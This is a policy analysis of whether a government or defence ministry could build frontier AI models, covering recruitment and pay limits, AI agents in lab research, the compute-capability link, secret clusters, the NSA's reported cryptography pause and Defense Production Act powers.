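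The unit gets around the pay limit by asking its members for only three weeks a year, which is enough time to advise generals on what to buy and whom to hire but not to build a model. Critics also pointed to a conflict of interest, because the members' companies sell to the military or want to. The Army said members would not work on matters involving their own employers, which keeps them from advising on some of the subjects they know best.

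A larger scheme, US Tech Force, followed in December 2025. The Trump administration wanted about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, to spend two years in federal agencies for roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Technology companies agreed to lend managers and to consider participants for jobs afterwards. The scheme could suit a young engineer, who would lose less money and gain contacts. But it is for building software across the government, and few people who have led a frontier training run are early in their careers and looking for work.

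The Pentagon can also borrow staff through its Public-Private Talent Exchange, in which a company keeps paying its employee while they work for the department. This avoids the salary limit, but the employee's income still comes from a firm with an interest in the department's decisions.

Tech Force is partly an attempt to rebuild technical expertise that the government had recently given up. In March 2025 the government closed 18F, a team of about 90 people who built software for federal agencies. That spring almost all the staff of the Defense Digital Service, which had merged into the CDAO, resigned. When the CDAO closed its technology directorate, it also abolished the post of chief technology officer, which was less than four years old. An official did not tell MeriTalk what would happen to the directorate's employees.

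Britain has had more success recruiting through the AI Security Institute, a state body set up in 2023 to test advanced models. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI to be its chief technology officer. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised research posts at up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but about a sixteenth of the average cost of an employee at OpenAI's British arm.

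The institute's success shows that some lab researchers will accept a large pay cut. It could offer them early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish much of their work, and a purpose many in the field believe in. It also hired quickly by government standards.

A defence ministry that wanted to train its own frontier model would find it difficult to copy the institute. The institute looks for weaknesses in models that companies have already built, and about a hundred good people can do a lot of that work. Training a competitive model takes a larger staff, including specialists in pretraining and in running very large clusters of chips. The ministry would also have to keep more of its work secret, and it would lose some candidates who are willing to test models for safety but not to build them for an army.

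### Do AI agents make researchers less scarce?

Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, a figure that is also the subject of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In a published estimate, Anthropic also said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

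IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the second figure. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated each one on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No type of work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work.

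The change has been strikingly fast, though the exact level is uncertain because Anthropic's own model did the rating and the share of tasks doesn't measure their importance. The figure for code is even harder to interpret. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that engineers might become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

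OpenAI's evidence suggests the same. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, while before June they had run for less time in total than people worked. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, although Fortune (2026) described the figure as three days of research "output". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November the agents could finish, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference.

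An optimist about government programmes could argue that the shortage of specialists now matters less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. AI agents, which need no salary or shares, are taking over much of the engineering that used to require hundreds of well-paid specialists. A ministry could rent these agents, and a small team with clearances might then do work that once took a large one. OpenAI says it has built the equivalent of a research intern and wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the federal pay limit could have almost no effect on the government's ability to train a model.

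The opposite argument is that agents help the labs most, because the labs have the best ones. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that a lab can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside has access. If that research leads to a better model, the lab's next agents will be better too. Anthropic is counting on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up AI development.

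Agents are also expensive. In August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over a 250-day working year. The heaviest-using 10% were each using more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year, and the figure for top users had reached $23,000 a day by November. Spending had recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A ministry with 500 researchers who each used $7,000 a day would pay $875 million a year. A lab can run its own agents at the cost of the computing, whereas a ministry would normally pay the supplier's profit as well.

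The ministry would also need the supplier's permission, because both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their services to develop competing models. The Pentagon could try to negotiate an exception, but its dispute with Anthropic makes an agreement with that company harder.

Estimates differ on how much AI can speed up the labs' progress. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to increase its staff's productivity by about ten times as much as it had so far to double the company's overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the company's productivity figures but suggests that progress would double much sooner, once people worked about five times as fast. In both estimates, progress rises by less than productivity. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and OpenAI says that computing power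 could hold back progress more as other obstacles disappear.

For now the second argument is stronger. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and its agents do very little high-level planning. A person had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The labs are also still hiring. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold while Claude took over most of its coding, although many of the new employees may work in sales and support. A government with good agents could manage with fewer engineers than a lab needed in 2024, but it would need more computing power per engineer and would still have to hire the few people who know which experiments are worth running.

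## How closely does capability follow spending?

Building the most capable AI models takes very large resources, but some of the biggest spenders do not lead. Amazon invests more in data centres than any other company, yet its Ergo model passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Chinese labs have come within months of the leaders on much smaller budgets. Overtaking a leader is much harder than copying one, which is cheap partly because the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year.

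### The premise

Budgets indicate who can build the best model only if, at a given time, developers with more money and compute have more capable models. This isn't always the case. A company may spend its money on something other than frontier models, as Amazon does when it builds data centres for its customers. It may also spend the money on frontier models but choose worse methods or data than its rivals.

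If no developer can have the best model with far fewer resources than its rivals, then a defence ministry with a small AI budget cannot have it. This is a weaker assumption, and the evidence for it is much stronger.

### What more training compute buys

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the link between compute and performance on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and fitted this equation:

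ln(odds of a correct answer) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The odds are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. "Period" stands for methods the whole field adopted over time, "developer" for a company's own know-how, and "remainder" for anything specific to one model. If those three stay the same, ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A score of 50 percent would rise to 69 percent, and a score of 80 percent to 90 percent.

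Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains only about a third of the differences in performance among all 809 models, but they attribute 80–90 percent of the best models' performance to it. The top score rose from 30 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and they calculate that growth in compute could account for the whole rise.

That calculation assumes that training GPT-4.5 took about 4×10²⁷ operations, roughly 60 times Epoch AI's estimate. With Epoch AI's figure in the same equation, compute explains about 60 percent of the rise and is still the largest single cause. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but still mattered most.

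Developers also differ greatly in how much capability they get from their compute. The most efficient developer in the study needed about one-sixtieth as much compute as small developers to reach the same capability. Even within one company, and after allowing for release dates, models near the top of the range were about 40 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers newer models, including reasoning models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predict the model's score with an S-shaped curve, σ:

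score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. A single capability score per model can't show specialisation. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images.

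*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites estimates, based on Epoch AI's work, that imply a model gains about 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in training compute if methods stay the same. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates to show how far actual models depart from that.

| Model | Release | Training operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 126 |
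| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 148 |

Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, which should have put it about 31 points ahead, but it was only one point ahead. GPT-5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4, enough to explain 7 of the 24 points between them. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and each score could be off by several points, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain why Grok 4's lead was 30 points smaller than expected.

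Better methods and data probably explain most of the rest. Labs pay for those mainly outside the final training run, so the size of that run is a poor measure of what a lab spent to reach a given level of capability. Total R&D spending is a better measure, and OpenAI spent far more on R&D than Z.ai or MiniMax did.

### Do the biggest spenders have the best models?

The leading models of late 2026 come from very well-funded labs. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

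Spending does not explain how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rank. Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, and OpenAI was using about 50% more than Anthropic. The ranking also depends on the test. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

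Amazon's capital spending is the largest, but its results are further from the top. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo, which it released on 1 December, and for rival models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five models completed on four of the tests.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
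| Amazon's private set of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

Ergo beats Opus 5.5 on the public coding test but trails it by 20 points on Amazon's private one. Amazon considers the private test more objective because it keeps those tasks out of training. The tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, so any bias probably favours Ergo.

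The comparison with Opus 5.5 is a little unfair because Amazon built Ergo to be fast and cheap. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo completed the coding tasks about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 and at a tenth of the cost, or $1.41 per task. If a user could spot failed attempts for free, each success would cost about $2 with Ergo and $17 with Opus 5.5. But Amazon's models were behind before Ergo, too. *Amazon Steps Forward* reports that Amazon's Nova 2 Pro scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index when the leader scored 73.

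Much of Amazon's investment also pays for computing that other companies use, especially Anthropic. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much of that computing its own model developers get. Ergo's results therefore show that capital expenditure is a bad guide to who leads, but they are weaker evidence of what Amazon could achieve if it gave its own lab most of its chips.

Meta is a better test, because it set out to catch up with the leaders. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI was using, and it had moved much of its effort to frontier AI and hired researchers at extraordinary pay. In April 2026 its Muse Spark scored 155 on the ECI, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the month before. In October it released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) called them an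 important test of Meta's AI investments.

Meta's spending brought it close to the leading AI developers in little more than a year, but it has not clearly overtaken any of them. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index and that only Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's tests. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then held the top five places, followed by a Google model at 50, so Meta's model either scored no higher than that or was missing from the ranking.

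The Chinese labs have achieved far more with less money. At the prices and utilisation used earlier for Grok 4, the final training run for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $11 million. The model came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI, five months after GPT-5's release. But Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

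### How followers catch up cheaply

A follower can skip some of a leader's failed experiments because research papers, rumours and the leader's products reveal which ideas worked. Denain and Wu point out that just knowing something is possible helps a company decide where to put its effort.

A follower can also use a technique called distillation, in which it sends a large number of questions and tasks to a leader's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower pays for the answers but not for the research behind them. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude this way.

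Progress across the field also lowers the cost of development. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, 15 percent after correcting for guessing. Over about two years, the compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

Using a model of a given standard is also becoming much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

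The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it, so part of the early fall may come from lower profit margins rather than better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects other estimates, which range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

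These are prices for running a model, and the cost of training the best models has been rising. But cheap running also helps developers who are behind, because they can use a better model's answers as training data.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model, unlike those of closed models such as Claude and GPT. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the delay on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous measurement, in October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

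Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 152 in April 2026, more than GPT-5 had scored the previous August but less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had in November. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158. At 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a developer would need about 3.4 times as much compute to make up 8 points without better methods.

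Open-weight models may trail the frontier by more than four months in some uses. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute had put the cyber lag at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

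The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October so that most of it relied on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on leaked answers, so public tests may make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. The gap could also have grown because the new tests are harder in areas where open-weight models are weak.

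### Why followers rarely overtake

A follower can copy only what a leader has already built. Once it catches up, it has to find out for itself which ideas work next, which takes the same expensive experiments that everyone else needs.

Leaders also benefit from the methods that help followers. If a published technique makes training three times as efficient for everyone, a lab with ten times as much compute as its rival still has ten times as much effective compute. The larger lab may even benefit more than its rival. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains it identifies: the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as compute grows, so the labs with the most compute gained the most.

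A follower that stays four months behind the leaders is improving as fast as they are but not catching up. The comparison also covers only released models, and the leaders may have better ones they haven't released.

A follower could still get ahead in a particular field, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on DeepSWE. The leaders' general advantage could also shrink if they can't keep increasing their compute at the current pace. Progress would then depend more on new methods, which a smaller lab might find first. But that lab would need to keep its discovery secret long enough to use it, or richer competitors would apply it on a larger scale.

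### A good model or the best one?

Falling costs help a military that wants a good model. An open-weight model half a year behind the best may be all it needs for routine office work, and a small ally can afford to run one.

The delay matters more when an opponent uses AI too. A network defender with an older model could miss a weakness that an attacker with the newest one finds. An open-weight model gives no lasting advantage, because the opponent can download the same one. The gap between open-weight and frontier models is widest on long, unsupervised work. On Amazon's very long tasks, the best open-weight model succeeded about a fifth of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded nearly three-quarters of the time.

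A military that wants the best model therefore has to buy it from whichever lab is ahead, or match the leading labs' resources and accept that it may still end up behind them, as Meta has. An advantage of buying is that several labs are competing to be first. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index on 27 October 2026, and by 17 November at least three other models had passed it. A military with contracts at several labs could have switched to one of those, but one that had spent its whole budget on its own model would have had to wait for its next training run.

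## Could a government train the most capable models itself, openly or in secret?

The US government could afford to train a frontier model, but it would need years to build the computers and hire the staff unless it took over those of the private labs. Public counts could miss a secret programme with a few hundred thousand chips, but one as large as OpenAI's would be very hard to hide. Reports from December 2026 suggest, but do not prove, that the latest advances in breaking codes with AI came from private labs rather than the US code-breaking agency, the National Security Agency (NSA).

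### What a secret programme would need

A secret programme would need the same chips, electricity, buildings and researchers as a public one. The table estimates the physical requirements for four sizes of cluster. It uses New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The lower power figure is based on the power per H100-equivalent of OpenAI's fleet in late 2025, and the higher figure is based on New Carlisle's.

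| H100-equivalents | What the cluster could do | Share of AI chips sold by end of 2025 | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71,000 | One run the size of Grok 4's in nine months | 0.4% | About 0.1 GW | $3.6 billion |
| 300,000 | The new entrant's yearly programme | 1.5% | 0.3–0.5 GW | $15 billion |
| 1 million | Over half of OpenAI's work in late 2025 | 5% | 1.1–1.6 GW | $50 billion |
| 1.74 million | All of OpenAI's work in late 2025 | 9% | 1.9–2.7 GW | $87 billion |

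Chip sales are the weakest of the possible traces of a secret project. Nvidia has to report its revenue to investors, but it doesn't publish a list of buyers, and a government could order through a company that assembles servers. The sale would then appear in Nvidia's accounts without revealing who had the chips.

At the end of 2025, owners other than the five hyperscalers had about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. If that total is uncertain by 10 to 20 percent, which is less than the margin of error for a single lab, then a rough estimate is that a cluster of 600,000 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents could be hidden within that uncertainty. That is between a third and two-thirds of what OpenAI was using. The number that could be hidden grows with the world's stock of chips, but the leading labs' fleets are growing too.

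Electricity use is harder to conceal. A cluster of a million H100-equivalents would continuously draw roughly a fifth to a quarter of New York City's average consumption. A utility would have to plan for that load, and its plans usually go before a state regulator. A government could build its own gas turbines instead, but these need pipelines and give off heat.

Epoch AI estimates the power of private data centres partly from satellite images of their cooling equipment, and a foreign intelligence service has better images. Burying the machines would not do much to hide them, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat that has to leave the site. Splitting the cluster into ten sites of about 100 megawatts each would work better, since each would look like an ordinary data centre. But the sites would need very fast links, and training across them would be less efficient.

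A government could hide what a data centre is for more easily than the building itself. The NSA's data centre in Utah, with a reported capacity of 65 megawatts, was publicly known before it opened, but outsiders know little about what it computes. Amazon has announced nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity for US agencies. Satellite images would not show whether part of that capacity was training a large model or answering analysts' questions.

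Recruiting researchers could expose a secret project too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the researchers were working on a bomb. AI labs already publish little, so a halt in publication would reveal less today. But the field is small, and colleagues would notice if dozens of people who know how to train frontier models left for jobs they couldn't describe. Security clearance rules would also exclude many of them.

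The money could stay secret from the public, though not from the congressional committees that oversee intelligence. The United States spent about $106 billion on civilian and military intelligence in fiscal 2024, according to the government's published totals. The new entrant's budget of $7.5 billion would take about 7 percent of that. OpenAI's planned compute bill for 2026 would take almost half, and cuts that deep to other intelligence programs would be hard to hide.

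A government could also avoid most of these costs if a lab agreed to share the weights of an unreleased model. Training that model further on classified data would take far fewer chips than training one from scratch, and the result might be better at some secret tasks than anything on sale. The government would then have a secret capability, but the private lab would still have done the expensive initial training.

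### Secret leads in cryptography

Governments have kept important discoveries secret for decades. The best precedent comes from GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency. In 1970, GCHQ researcher James Ellis proposed that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. Three MIT researchers published essentially the same method in 1977, and it became a foundation of internet security under the name RSA. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997.

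The NSA's lead in another part of cryptography lasted longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. Its researchers had found a powerful general attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built the cipher to withstand it. The NSA apparently knew the attack already. After talking to the agency, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret, as Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed in 1994. By then the academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had rediscovered and published the attack, about 16 years after IBM found it.

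These leads depended on ideas that could be developed without large amounts of electricity. Cocks worked out his method in one evening. The agencies also employed many of the world's best cryptographers when few universities taught cryptography. In AI, private companies employ most of the specialists, and testing an idea often takes thousands of chips.

Frontier models still depend partly on know-how, so the precedent is somewhat relevant. A method that made training ten times as efficient would make a hidden cluster of 71,000 H100-equivalents as useful as one of 710,000 without it. A small secret team could conceivably find such a method, but the labs are more likely to, because they run far more experiments and can see which ideas still work in large models.

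### The NSA's request to the labs

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave the public an unusual look in December 2026 at how private and secret research compare. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal it.

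Anthropic (2026) confirmed part of this account in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to them. They did not mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

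VandeHei found it unclear whether all the labs had complied with the pause. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report of 7 December, cites two unnamed people who said that all three had. According to these sources, Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and let the agency see any significant findings first.

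The labs may have overtaken the NSA. If the NSA had a secret model that was better at mathematics than the labs' models, it would probably have found the same weaknesses earlier. It would then have had less to learn from a first look and less reason for alarm, but VandeHei writes that the labs' progress "spooked" it.

But the NSA would have had good reason to ask for a pause even if it had found them years ago. It might have been using them to read foreign messages, and publishing them would lead its targets to change their systems. IBM kept quiet in the 1970s after talks with the NSA, which was protecting a technique it apparently knew. VandeHei notes that some of the NSA's best tools have long been highly classified, so outsiders can't check what it had.

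The NSA's public warning on 2 December counts somewhat against that explanation. It urged organisations to move quickly to encryption without these weaknesses, which would also end any secret use of them. But an agency might give up an old advantage once it expected rivals to find it, so the labs' progress could have forced the warning whether or not the NSA was ahead.

The labs probably reached at least some of these results first. That is weaker evidence about who has the best general-purpose model, because the NSA could be behind in AI but ahead in code-breaking, where it has specialised hardware and decades of classified research. The episode shows that private models can now make discoveries that a leading intelligence agency takes seriously, and that the government learned of these discoveries from the companies.

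### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as yardsticks

If the government worked in the open, it could spend far more. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how much from two precedents. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4 percent of US economic output in its most expensive year. NASA spent about 0.8 percent at the peak of the Apollo programme. The table converts these shares into today's money, using the US output of about $30.5 trillion that the study's figures imply, and compares them with current AI spending.

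| Programme | Yearly spending | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-era NASA at its peak | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Four hyperscalers' 2026 capital expenditure | $730 billion | 2.4% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute, 2026 rate | About $90 billion | 0.3% |
| Pentagon's computing request, if spent in one year | $46 billion | 0.15% |
| New entrant's budget | $7.5 billion | 0.02% |

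Two companies are therefore spending about three-quarters as much on compute as the United States spent on the atomic bomb, relative to the size of the economy. The hyperscalers' investment is three times peak spending on the Apollo program, although much of it serves ordinary customers.

At $38 billion per gigawatt, an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion would pay for about 6.4 gigawatts of data centres in a single year. Forecasters expected OpenAI to reach 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, after years of building.

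Berg and Ho calculated how large a training run such a budget could support. They assumed three years of spending at Apollo's peak rate, four-fifths of it on hardware, and chips that improve by 30 percent a year for the same price. The machine would perform about 1.2×10²⁹ operations in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. A second method, which pooled most of the AI chips in the United States, gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3×10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate was 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 400 times as many as in Grok 4's run.

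Their estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power looks too low. They concluded that electricity would not hold the project back, since gas plants with a capacity of 8.8 gigawatts were already due to open in 2027. But they appear to have assumed that a chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed uses only 40 percent of its power, whereas chips in a large training run draw most of their full power. Without that assumption, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the planned gas capacity. At the ratio for OpenAI's fleet in late 2025, it would need about 29 gigawatts.

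Berg and Ho also leave out the political difficulties and acknowledge that the experiments needed before such a large training run would take time. Their figure is better read as an upper limit on what the country could do with its computers than as a forecast. They estimate that just putting the nation's AI computing under one organisation would give it four or five times as much as the largest project has.

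### Money is a matter of priority, for now

The US defence budget is about $1 trillion a year, including one-time funding. A frontier programme on the new entrant's budget would take less than 1 percent of it. Matching OpenAI's planned $50 billion compute bill would take about 5 percent, not much more than the $40.6 billion that Senate appropriators provided for multiyear munitions contracts. Congress could have put that money into AI computing but considered missiles more urgent, a defensible choice in a year when the country had fought a war and run down its stocks.

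The US government may not be able to afford to match the labs' spending for much longer. OpenAI's compute spending has been roughly tripling each year. If that continued, matching it would take about 15 percent of today's US defence budget in 2027 and 45 percent in 2028. Congress would not agree to that in peacetime. The labs may not sustain such growth either, but their customers pay for part of it.

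### What money alone cannot fix

Anthropic has signed computing commitments that stretch to 2045. The Pentagon would need special permission to make similar commitments, because federal law generally forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not yet provided. A supplier would also charge more if a later Congress could cancel the deal. Congress does sometimes approve purchases over several years, as it has for munitions.

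Chips are another problem, because the largest buyers reserve production far ahead. Suppliers could probably still provide the roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents that the Pentagon's request could buy. An Apollo-sized budget would buy nearly 5 million a year, about a quarter of all sold by the end of 2025. Purchases on that scale would raise prices and take some chips that would otherwise have gone to American labs.

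Building the power supply takes longest. Berg and Ho cite earlier Epoch AI research finding that plants larger than 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build. They point out that data centres can go up much faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, when 16 months would have been impressive. But secure construction would slow a government down.

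If Congress provided the money in early 2027 and the government matched the 16-month schedule, its first model would arrive in early 2029, after a nine-month training run. By then the labs would have released several more generations of models. This timeline leaves no time for contracts, experiments or a failed run. The people able to lead the work would also have to accept federal pay or come from a contractor.

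### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The government could shorten some of these delays with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

The most useful power is the priority rating. A supplier that receives a rated contract must, with some exceptions, accept it and fill it before other customers' orders. Nvidia could have to fill the Pentagon's chip orders before Microsoft's, and a turbine maker could also have to supply the Pentagon first. The act also lets the government lend money to expand production or promise to buy what a new factory makes. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project had similar priority for scarce materials.

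Priority orders have limits. The government still has to pay for what it orders, so it still needs an appropriation. The act excludes employment contracts, so the President could not use it to draft researchers. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is outside American jurisdiction, though Nvidia could supply the government with chips meant for other customers.

Berg and Ho suggest that a project could also requisition electricity from existing power plants. Congress let the act's general power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so the government would probably have to buy the electricity through priority orders. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Taking over a lab outright would therefore probably require a new law, and the Constitution would require fair compensation,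 which would be enormous for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

It is unclear whether the act could force a lab to hand over its model. Commerce Department rules normally let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms. A lab that sells access to its model but not the weights could rely on the first exception. The government could reply that the department may override these exceptions and that software is as vital to defence as steel. Pentagon officials reportedly threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 but then designated the company a supply-chain risk, so no court has ruled on the question.

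### Three forms a programme could take

| | State laboratory | State-funded consortium | Direction of private labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the computers | The government | The government and companies | Companies |
| Who employs the researchers | The government or a contractor | Mostly companies, on loan | Companies |
| When it could start training | After years of building | Sooner, if companies share computers | At once |
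| Main strength | Control and secrecy | Combined staff and compute | The best current models |
| Main weakness | Starts far behind | Rivals must share their secrets | Depends on cooperation |

A state laboratory would resemble Los Alamos, where the University of California ran the bomb project's research for the government. Private companies built and operated much of the rest of the project, and the chemical company DuPont ran the plutonium works for a fee of one dollar. In 1942 no firm had a competing bomb programme or paying customers for one. A new state AI laboratory would have to catch up with companies that already have AI programmes and paying customers, so it would probably need a contractor's pay scale and several years to do so.

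A consortium would let companies keep their staff while working on a shared project. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, by Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes roughly this arrangement. Participating companies would have clearance to work on the most dangerous projects, labelled "Red", and every AI company under US jurisdiction would have to disclose research above a certain level of risk.

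Such cooperation can go wrong, as it did at Sematech, which 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987 with about half its money from the government. The members were reluctant to share their best manufacturing methods, so Sematech shifted towards helping their equipment suppliers. Frontier labs would have even more to lose by sharing, since a single training method can put a lab months ahead.

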